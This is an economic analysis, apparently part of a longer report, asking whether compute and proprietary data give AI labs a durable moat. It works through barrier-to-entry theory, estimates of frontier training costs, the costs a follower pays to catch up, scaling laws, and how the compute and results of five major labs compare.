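# Compute, proprietary data and durable advantage in AI: how to evaluate the claim

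## What a moat is and how to state the claim so that it can fail

A moat is a business advantage that lets a firm earn more than its cost of capital and that rivals cannot copy before the firm has recovered its investment. The cost of capital is the yearly return investors could get elsewhere at a similar risk. Many people in and around the AI industry believe that compute (the computing capacity firms use to develop, train and run AI models) and proprietary data (data that one firm can use and keep from its rivals) provide a moat. Others think rivals catch up too fast for either to matter. Both camps often state their case so loosely that no fact could count against it.

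### Who sells what

Chip makers such as Nvidia design the processors that do the arithmetic. Their largest customers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that own data centres on a very large scale. Most of them rent capacity to other firms. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to develop frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and sell access to them by subscription or by the token, a short piece of text. Application companies build a product for a particular job on top of a model, such as a coding assistant or a tool for lawyers. Some firms work in several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, develops the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine, so "Google has a moat" could refer to any of the four layers.

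Labs own little of the hardware they use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel (2026) estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for Anthropic and OpenAI, though other companies may build it and rent it to them.

Labs use compute to train models and to serve them, and the two costs behave differently. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes pre-training, the main phase of training, as a large outlay made once per generation of models, taking millions of processor-hours over weeks or months. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users, which a lab does billions of times. Training is therefore a fixed cost, which stays the same however much the lab sells, while each extra answer adds a marginal cost. Suppose a model costs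 $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to serve. A lab that sells 100 trillion tokens over the model's life has an average cost of $11 per million, and a lab that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $2. Economists call this fall in average cost scale economies.

A cost is sunk if the firm cannot recover it by leaving the market. What a lab spends on a training run is sunk. What it spends on chips is only partly sunk, because it can sell them. A long contract to rent a data centre falls between the two, depending on whether anyone will take it over. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's relative caution by saying that even a slight miscalculation of compute spending could ruin it. By October, its compute commitments came to roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) count in *Anthropic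 Files Its S-1*.

### Moats and barriers to entry

The investor Warren Buffett popularized the term "moat". *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) quotes a 1999 article in which he told investors to care more about a company's advantage and how long it will last than about how much its industry will grow or change society. His letter for 2007 to the shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, his holding company, is stricter. He wrote that a moat protects high returns on invested capital, and that "a moat that must be continuously rebuilt will eventually be no moat at all". On that ground he ruled out industries prone to rapid and continuous change, which would seem to include AI.

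Two of Buffett's companies show that a business with a durable advantage may need very little new capital or a lot of it. See's, a chocolate maker, needed only $32 million of new capital between 1972 and 2007 and earned $1.35 billion before tax in that time. FlightSafety, which trains pilots, had to keep buying simulators for new aircraft. Its yearly operating earnings grew by $159 million from 1996 to 2007 on $509 million of added net investment, a return of 31%, and Buffett still credited it with a durable competitive advantage. A lab that trains a new model every few months looks far more like FlightSafety than like See's, so the question is how much of its earnings the next round of spending will absorb.

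Morningstar's *Economic Moat Ratings* measure durability in years. The investment research firm's analysts call a moat narrow if they expect it to hold off rivals for at least ten years and wide if they expect at least twenty. Hardly any single AI model could meet that standard. The definition at the start of this section instead ties the required length of time to payback, so a model that rivals match in six months can still pass if it earns back its cost in five months.

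A barrier to entry is a related idea, but economists have never agreed on how to define it. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. Bain (1956) defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, and its height as the extent to which established sellers "can persistently raise their prices above competitive levels ...". Stigler (1968) defined it as a cost of producing that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear but firms already in it do not.

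Suppose a training run costs every lab $1 billion. Under Bain's definition, that cost is a barrier to entry if it keeps newcomers out while the existing labs charge high prices. Under Stigler's definition, it is not a barrier, because the existing labs paid the same amount. There would be a barrier under his definition if the early labs had trained on web text for free and a newcomer now had to pay publishers for it.

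*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show which definition helps to predict entry. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold. Production costs nothing, but an entrant must first sink a cost F. Each firm then chooses its output taking the others' output as given (Cournot competition). A monopolist charges 1/2 and takes in 1/4. If N entrants join it, each of the N + 1 firms takes in 1/(N + 2)², so the entrants can all cover their costs only if F is smaller than that. F must be below 1/9 for one entrant, 1/16 for two and 1/25 for three. The condition doesn't depend on what the incumbent once paid. If F is 0.12, nobody enters and the monopolist goes on charging 1/2, even if it sank 0.12 itself, in which case there is no barrier by Stigler's definition.

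The model also shows that how much the cost of a training run deters entry depends on the size of the market. An entry cost of $10 billion keeps out all newcomers if the market would bring a monopolist $20 billion over the life of the investment, but lets in four if it would bring a monopolist $100 billion. If revenue rises faster than training costs, the barrier can therefore fall even as those costs rise steeply.

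Neither definition includes time. The US government quoted the economist Dennis Carlton's complaint about this in its note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), and explained that its agencies generally counted entry as timely only if it would occur within two years. McAfee and Mialon address the problem by distinguishing two kinds of barrier. An economic barrier is a cost that only newcomers must bear, while an antitrust barrier is a cost that delays entry, even if every firm has had to pay it. The antitrust sense is the useful one for AI, because followers do arrive and the dispute is over how long they take.

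### The argument over scale

The case for compute as a moat grew out of scaling laws. Measurements from 2020 onwards showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and training compute grow. The argument is that if spending more produces a better model, the firm that can spend the most should win.

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document in which he denied this and concluded, "We have no secret sauce". It leaked, and on 4 May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. Sernau based his case on what had happened since someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA in early March. Within weeks, hobbyists and universities had adapted it for about $100 a time using LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole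 model. One result, Vicuna, cost $300 to train, and its makers rated it close to Google's own chatbot, though Sernau thought their method of evaluation suspect. Meanwhile, Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking their knowledge with them.

The $100 and $300 covered only the last step of training. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and Vicuna was trained on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had posted online. So the document is good evidence that a follower can cheaply approach a model someone else has paid for, but weak evidence about the cost of getting ahead. Sernau did cite one family of models that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch, but those models used the design of GPT-3, which was nearly three years old by then.

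Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were "comparable in quality". According to figures collected in *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 70% of the paid tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, in October 2026. Closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token and still took 72% of the money. The prediction is hard to check because a critic can cite this spending as evidence that it failed, while a supporter can reply that the free models were not yet comparable.

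OpenAI now argues most openly for the scale view. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo that OpenAI sent investors in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI had an interest in the argument, since it and Anthropic were both moving towards a stock-market listing, as Quartz (2026) noted. Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis had published Sernau's document, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they earn more from each unit and can outbid everyone else. Grogan, by contrast, argues that pre-training at scale is not a durable moat and that text from the public web, which makes up most of the training data, is not proprietary to any firm. Grogan allows for a data moat only in what a firm gathers through fine-tuning and serving particular customers.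 On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company claims that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

### Five parts of a testable claim

"They have the most GPUs" (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) may be true without implying anything about profit or about next year. A version that could be proved wrong must specify the firm, the layer in which it competes, its rivals, the resource, the length of time and the outcome.

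OpenAI's memo is useful for practice because it contains figures. OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, about a third more than the 1.4 it estimated for Anthropic. It expected Anthropic to reach 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, planned 30 for itself by 2030, and called its lead "materially ahead and widening". For data, an example is Morningstar's claim about CrowdStrike, a security software company whose moat rating it raised to wide in the first half of 2026. The claim is that CrowdStrike collects data on attacks from its customers, the data improve its detection, and better detection brings more customers and more data. This cycle is known as a data feedback loop.

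| Part | Compute claim, rewritten | Data claim, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and layer | OpenAI, as a lab selling access to models | CrowdStrike, as an application company selling security software |
| Rivals | Anthropic | Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet |
| Resource | At least a third more compute than Anthropic, in H100-equivalents, which Anthropic cannot match by renting | Records of attacks on its customers, which the rivals can neither buy nor collect |
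| Time | January 2027 to December 2028 | Three years from mid-2026 |
| Outcome | A return above the cost of capital on the money spent on the extra compute | A lead in independent detection tests that widens as customers are added, and a return above the cost of capital |

The compute claim uses H100-equivalents, which express any AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed, because a gigawatt measures electricity and newer chips do more work per watt. The claim can fail in two ways. Anthropic might close the gap before 2029, which would mean compute was never scarce enough to be a moat. Or the gap might hold and OpenAI might still not earn back the money, which would mean the extra compute did not bring the benefits OpenAI claimed. There is already some reason to watch for the second outcome, because in the same week as the memo Anthropic, which has less compute, announced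 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The claim also covers only Anthropic, and a moat in the whole market would have to hold against Google too.

Three years is far short of the twenty that a wide moat implies, but waiting until 2046 to judge the claim is impractical. The detection tests give an earlier sign. If CrowdStrike's lead over its rivals in those tests stops growing while its customers multiply, more data no longer improves detection and the loop has broken, whatever its sales. Morningstar cites strong revenue growth from CrowdStrike's AI products, but good salesmanship could also produce that growth.

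People stating the claim most often leave out the outcome, and the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion show why it matters. Morningstar considers their data highly proprietary and sees no credible threat to them from AI, but it still removed their wide-moat ratings, partly because their past returns on capital had been poor.

### Leads, moats and shared barriers

A lead means that one firm's model is better, or its data centres are larger, on a given date, while a moat is a claim about what happens afterwards. Leads in AI are short at present, with open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. Nicolas argues that this does not matter, because by the time rivals match a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the lab has released the next, so the question is "who stays ahead". Nicolas cites the price premium for closed models on OpenRouter, which grew from 4.3 times in January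 2026 to 6.2 times in October. This is only suggestive evidence, because OpenRouter is one marketplace and the average price also moves with the mix of models that developers choose. Nicolas is right that a chain of short leads can amount to a moat, provided that each model earns more than it cost and rivals cannot buy whatever lets the lab keep renewing its lead. FlightSafety is in that position, but under Buffett's rule about rebuilding it would not have a moat.

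A barrier may also protect several firms together without giving any of them an edge over the others. In Schmalensee's model, an entry cost of 0.05 leaves room for one incumbent and two entrants. Each earns 0.0625, a quarter more than the entry cost, and no fourth firm can profitably join them, yet none of the three has anything that the other two lack. If they competed harder on price than the model assumes, even that surplus could vanish. Patel's forecast about OpenAI and Anthropic is of this kind, since it would hold whichever of them came out ahead. Such a barrier matters greatly to a regulator, but it does not help an investor choose among the protected firms. Data may have the same limitation in security. Morningstar gives Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet wide moats as well, so CrowdStrike's records may do more to keep newcomers out than to give it an edge over those two.

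Once the claim is stated this way, it can be checked in the order in which it might fail. The first check is the cost of building a frontier model, because if a newcomer can easily afford one, much of the claim about compute fails. The next checks are whether more compute produces better models or cheaper serving, and who can secure the chips, power and money. Data comes next, both what firms buy or make and what they collect from users. The remaining checks are how long the lead lasts, how its earnings compare with its cost, and how concentrated each layer has become. The last step is to consider how economists and competition authorities interpret the result.

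## Estimating what it costs to build a frontier model

In Schmalensee's model, entry depends on one number, F, the cost a newcomer must sink before it can sell anything. Labs rarely publish that number for a frontier model, so outsiders have to estimate it by adding up the costs of the final training run, the earlier experiments and failed runs, the staff and the data. Most figures in circulation cover only the final run.

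### The final training run

The final run produces the model that a lab releases. Its cost is the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) times the price of a chip-hour. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and other evidence that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking the middle of each range (the geometric mean, since the three numbers are multiplied) gives about 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours, and a cost of about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses $340 million and Grogan estimates about $500 million, both within that range.

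If the size of the cluster is unknown, an analyst can start from the amount of arithmetic in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The assumed range is 15% to 35% for pre-training, and lower for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because its developer, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, published the chip-hours. Du estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its H800 chips peak at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision format DeepSeek used. At 23% utilisation the formula gives 2.6 million chip-hours, close to the 2.66 million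 that DeepSeek reported for pre-training. It would give 4 million at 15% and 1.7 million at 35%, so an error in the utilisation assumption can double the estimate.

### Amortised cost, rental price and cash outlay

Suppose a lab buys 10,000 chips for $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and trains a model on them for 90 days. The lab has spent $400 million but still owns the chips, so the run used up only the value they lost in those 90 days. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculate this amortised cost by multiplying the chips' value at the start of training by the fraction of a year they were used and by 0.32, which reflects how fast newer chips make old ones less valuable. Here it comes to about $32 million, plus electricity. Renting the same 21.6 million chip-hours at $2 each would cost about $43 million, because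 the price also covers power, buildings and the data centre owner's profit.

For real models the differences are larger. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, but that buying the hardware cost $800 million. Across all the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice the amortised ones. They consider amortised cost more useful for understanding the long-term economics of developing models, and purchase cost better for judging how much capital a firm needs and how much risk it takes.

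F is the rental bill for a lab that rents its chips, and the chips' loss of value for a lab that buys them. That loss may be much larger than the formula predicts if many firms are selling chips at the same time. In the example above, a lab that had to sell at half price after 90 days would lose $200 million, not $32 million.

The choice of method matters much less for the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues found that, for 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, the amortised cost had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, against 2.5-fold at rental prices. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts cost growth at 3.5-fold a year. This fits its estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year and performance per dollar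 by 49%, since 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4.

Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the projected cost for January 2027 is $1.1 billion at the older rate and $4.7 billion at the newer one. Individual models also depart from the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model.

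### Experiments, staff and data

Before the final training run, a lab tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Epoch AI used press reports on OpenAI's investor documents to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $480 million of that, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of released models.

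The total includes a guess about research compute. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion of research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which means $2 billion spent. Final runs would still be only 12% of the total if the $1 billion was the whole amount, and 8% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two Chinese labs that published their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending because they leave chips idle more often.

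Cottier and colleagues had assumed far less, putting a model's total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Their estimate covers the experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation behind one model, while Epoch AI's covers everything a company's researchers did in a year, including work for later models. The Cottier estimate is the better guide for a newcomer that wants to match one model, and Epoch AI's is better for one that wants to keep up for several generations.

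Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). That is 41 to 96 cents for each dollar of amortised hardware and energy, and roughly half as much for each dollar of compute at rental prices. They had to guess how much time each listed contributor spent on the model, and Gemini Ultra had 941 contributors. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentage may since have risen or fallen.

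They left out data, and that omission now matters more. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on it. The table applies these ratios to a final run the size of GPT-4.5's.

| Part | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Chip-hours × rental price | $390 million |
| Other compute for the same model | 0.2 to 3 times the final run | $80 million to $1.2 billion |
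| Research staff | 20% to 48% of all compute | $90 million to $750 million |
| Total before data | | $560 million to $2.3 billion |

The range is wide, but even its low end is 40% above the figure for the final run.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, by an assumed rental price of $2. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, an extension that let the model handle longer texts took 119,000, and the last stage, post-training, took 5,000. Many people took the total for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had written that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a system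 to see how much it contributes.)

DeepSeek's reported hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to a model of the same size and gets 2.5 million hours, so DeepSeek's figure fits the usual relation between size and compute. Other developers have disclosed similar amounts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 chip for Apertus-70B.

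The $5.6 million leaves out staff, data and the work on DeepSeek-V2, the earlier model in which DeepSeek had tested two of the main design ideas. It also leaves out the R1 series of reasoning models, whose outputs the company used in post-training V3, and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would come to about $82 million at the $40,000 each assumed earlier. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a run of this size would imply total research compute of $25 million to $58 million. That is a rough inference from three other companies, but it gives the order of magnitude.

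DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million for V3, and Dario Amodei's projection of $5 billion to $10 billion for frontier training by 2025 or 2026 was for more capable models that did not yet exist. Grogan treats the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, compares it with Amodei's projection, and concludes that DeepSeek did the work for about a thousandth of the price.

GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for V3. OpenAI had released it seven months earlier, and DeepSeek described the two models' performance as comparable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4o, or 3 to 15 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3.

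Du compares DeepSeek's V3 with GPT-4.5 and finds a 63-fold gap in training cost. American and Chinese labs paid about the same per FLOP, so the gap comes from the amount of compute, not cheap Chinese inputs. Du credits V3's architecture, a "mixture of experts" that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. But part of the gap must exist simply because GPT-4.5 was a much larger training run, whatever its design.

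### What a follower pays

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls over time, because chips improve and labs find better methods and data. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a follower t years behind pays F/gᵗ to match a model that cost the leader F. With F = $1 billion and g = 3, a follower four months behind (t = 1/3) pays about $690 million, and one a year behind pays about $330 million. Four months is a realistic lag, because Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by that much on average since January 2026.

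The hard part is finding g. It is the product of a hardware gain, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of 1.49 a year, and a software gain, on which estimates differ enormously. The most quoted estimate, by Ho and others, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, based on data for 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources with estimates between three- and fourfold, including a guess by Amodei.

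Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold, but it holds data and model size fixed, and most of the gain may come from better data. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the estimate to about tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closest to the follower's situation. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, including those that followers trained on the outputs of stronger models. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an interval from 2 to 200.

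| Software gain per year | g, with hardware | Cost after four months | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 2.4 | $750 million | $420 million |
| 3 (Ho and others, 2012–2023) | 4.5 | $610 million | $220 million |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 15 | $410 million | $67 million |
| 20 (MIRI) | 30 | $320 million | $34 million |

g = 3 is a cautious choice, because with the hardware gain included it implies that software efficiency only doubles each year. About 15 is a better central guess for 2026, though the evidence is poor. Ho warns that these trend lines often run through only a handful of models, and that labs may tune models to do well on the benchmarks. The gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a software gain of anywhere from 7-fold to 100-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high but a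 threefold gain was too low, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

The formula can give misleading estimates. The much-quoted rate of 13-fold a year in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) is for the price of using a given capability, not the cost of training it, so it cannot stand in for g. Hardware gains may not lower costs for a lab that rents its chips, because the rental price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

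Some software gains also grow with scale. Ho cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. So a follower with a small budget may get less than the full g.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out what a follower saves on experiments. Denain and Wu note that followers can learn from publications and rumours which ideas work, study a released model's behaviour, train on its outputs, or benefit from knowing that a result is possible. Suppose the leader spent $1 billion in total, including $100 million on the final run. At g = 3, the same run costs a follower $69 million four months later. A follower that needed no experiments would spend only that. A follower whose final runs took the same share of research compute as MiniMax's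 would spend about $310 million in total, and at Z.ai's share about $560 million. Both totals are well below the formula's $690 million.

The evidence for this saving is thin. MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs than OpenAI, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, some followers spend very little on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

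### When firms choose the cost of entry

So far F has been a cost set by technology, and when it is, a growing market lets more firms in. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this often doesn't happen. In some industries, firms choose how much to sink into research or advertising, because that spending makes buyers willing to pay more for the product. Sutton called such costs endogenous because they arise from competition within the market, unlike exogenous costs such as the price of a standard factory.

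In a simple version of the theory, buyers spend S in total and N identical firms compete in quantities, as in Schmalensee's model. Each firm earns S/N² before its sunk cost, F. If F is fixed, firms enter until S/N² equals F, so N = √(S/F). With F at $1 billion, a $16 billion market holds four firms and a $160 billion market holds twelve.

If firms can buy quality, and each 1% of extra quality raises the sunk cost by β%, they keep spending until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar of profit, and new firms enter until profits are gone. These conditions give N + 1/N − 2 = β/2, where N is the number of firms. The equation doesn't include market size, so if β is 4.5, there are four firms whether the market is $16 billion or $160 billion. Each firm spends $1 billion in the smaller market and $10 billion in the larger.

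Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. The largest markets could be very fragmented where firms advertised little, but even the largest stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

AI clearly meets the first condition, that the spending is sunk. Spending also rises as the market grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly compute bill between the first and second quarters of 2026, as its revenue rose sharply. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, which grows with sales in any industry, so only the research spending counts as evidence for Sutton's theory.

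The theory also assumes that buyers will pay for higher quality, which is only partly true in AI. On OpenRouter, the best models account for most of the spending but don't displace cheaper open-weight models.

Improving quality must also raise mainly fixed costs. If a better model costs much more to run, cheap models keep their customers and there is room for more firms. Larger models need more compute for each answer. Among 18 models, Du found that those with a 1% higher training cost had prices about 0.43% higher, though the statistical evidence is weak and a higher price may reflect a higher profit margin.

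Sutton's theory fits AI worst on imitation. In the theory, firms can count on keeping the quality advantage they pay for, but a lab's rivals can match its model within months at a fraction of the cost. That reduces the reward for outspending them, unless the lab earns most of its money before they catch up. If Sutton's mechanism is stronger than imitation, a market ten times larger will bring training budgets about ten times larger and roughly the same number of frontier labs. If imitation is stronger, budgets will grow more slowly than revenue and the number of labs near the frontier will increase.

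## Testing whether more compute buys better models

A lab that outspends its rivals gains little unless the extra compute makes its model noticeably better. The scaling laws behind the compute argument come from single experiments in which researchers trained many models the same way and changed only the scale. The gains were regular but diminished steeply. Comparing companies is harder because labs with more compute also differ in staff, methods and revenue.

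### Scaling laws as a production function

Economists use a production function to relate what a firm puts in to what it gets out. For a language model, the input is training compute, and the usual measure of output is the model's error in predicting the next token of unfamiliar text. Some of that error is irreducible, since nobody can predict every word another person will write. The rest is reducible, and it falls as a small power of compute:

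Reducible error = k × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the training compute, k is a constant and b is the exponent. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan estimated b at about 0.05 for language models. With that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible error, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰). DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which increased the training text in step with the size of the model, implies an exponent nearer 0.15, or a reduction of about 30% for each tenfold increase. The examples below use 0.05, which is less favourable to the claim that compute gives a durable advantage.

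Gains this small can still matter to users, because errors add up over a long task. If a coding agent, a model that works through a programming job by itself, must get 100 steps right in a row and has a 1% chance of failing at each, it finishes 37% of its jobs. The table starts from a training run costing $100 million and uses the simplifying assumption that the failure rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible error.

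| Cost of the run | Reducible error left | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 37% |
| $1 billion | 89% | 41% |
| $10 billion | 79% | 45% |
| $100 billion | 71% | 49% |

If each failed job costs the customer $100 of an engineer's time, moving from the $100 million model to the $1 billion model saves about $4.25 per attempt. The extra $900 million is worth spending once customers make about 210 million attempts. Moving to a $10 billion model saves almost the same amount per attempt but costs another $9 billion, so it needs about 2.1 billion attempts. Diminishing returns therefore don't stop labs from spending while the market grows quickly, but a lab needs a very large number of users to justify a small advantage.

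Labs can now use compute to improve models in ways other than pre-training. Reasoning models use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, and labs train them heavily with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to these methods. In a separate check of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration in one, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Compute used this way may mostly improve models on the kinds of task a lab trains them on, so any ranking of models partly depends on whether the test resembles those tasks.

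### Compute and results at five labs

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the best public figures for the compute each lab uses. The figures are for the end of 2025 and combine research, training and serving. The last column of the table applies the scaling law with b = 0.05, assuming the labs differ only in compute.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Predicted reducible error |
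|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | baseline |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.5% higher |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.9% higher |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.8% higher |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 5.3% higher |

OpenAI's 46% compute lead over Anthropic would give it only 1.9% less reducible error, which better methods could easily cancel. That lead is equivalent to about two months of progress if software efficiency improves tenfold a year, or about four months if it improves threefold.

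The estimates differ in quality. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converted the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips, using the mix of processors Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion instead and gets 1.64 million chips.

Anthropic has disclosed no such figure, so the estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on OpenAI's guess that it had 1.4 gigawatts. That is 74% of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, or rapid growth late in the year, could explain the difference. An estimate based on spending would give Anthropic about 0.73 million H100-equivalents, below the bottom of its range. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their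 chips between the labs and other businesses.

If the errors are independent, there is roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind and a 90% chance that it had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident about Anthropic, calling it "almost certainly well behind".

In 2026, AI companies' results did not match their ranking by compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $30 billion in April and reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. In May, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind, second in compute, was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, one of the fastest-growing areas of demand.

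Model rankings were no more orderly in 2024. Among models without a reasoning stage, the top score on Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, to Google, back to Anthropic and back to Google between May and December. Anthropic ended the year with an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 386,000. Leaving out reasoning models favors Anthropic, though, because OpenAI introduced them that September.

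Five labs are too few to settle much. Suppose a fair ranking of their models put Anthropic first and the other four in order of compute. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 match the compute order at least that well, so chance alone would produce such a match about 12% of the time. The labs are also all very large, so comparing them doesn't show what effect compute has at smaller scales. A comparison that included much smaller labs, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, would probably show a clearer link between compute and model quality.

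Research compute is the right quantity to compare, because serving customers doesn't improve a model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, while most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. If Anthropic's research share was 60%, OpenAI's lead in research compute was only 22%.

Labs buy compute with revenue, so the two would rise together even if compute did nothing for model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, and its large new chip contracts followed in 2026. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. A comparison of the labs in 2027 may find that the one with the best-selling models also has the most chips, but that would not show that the chips caused the sales.

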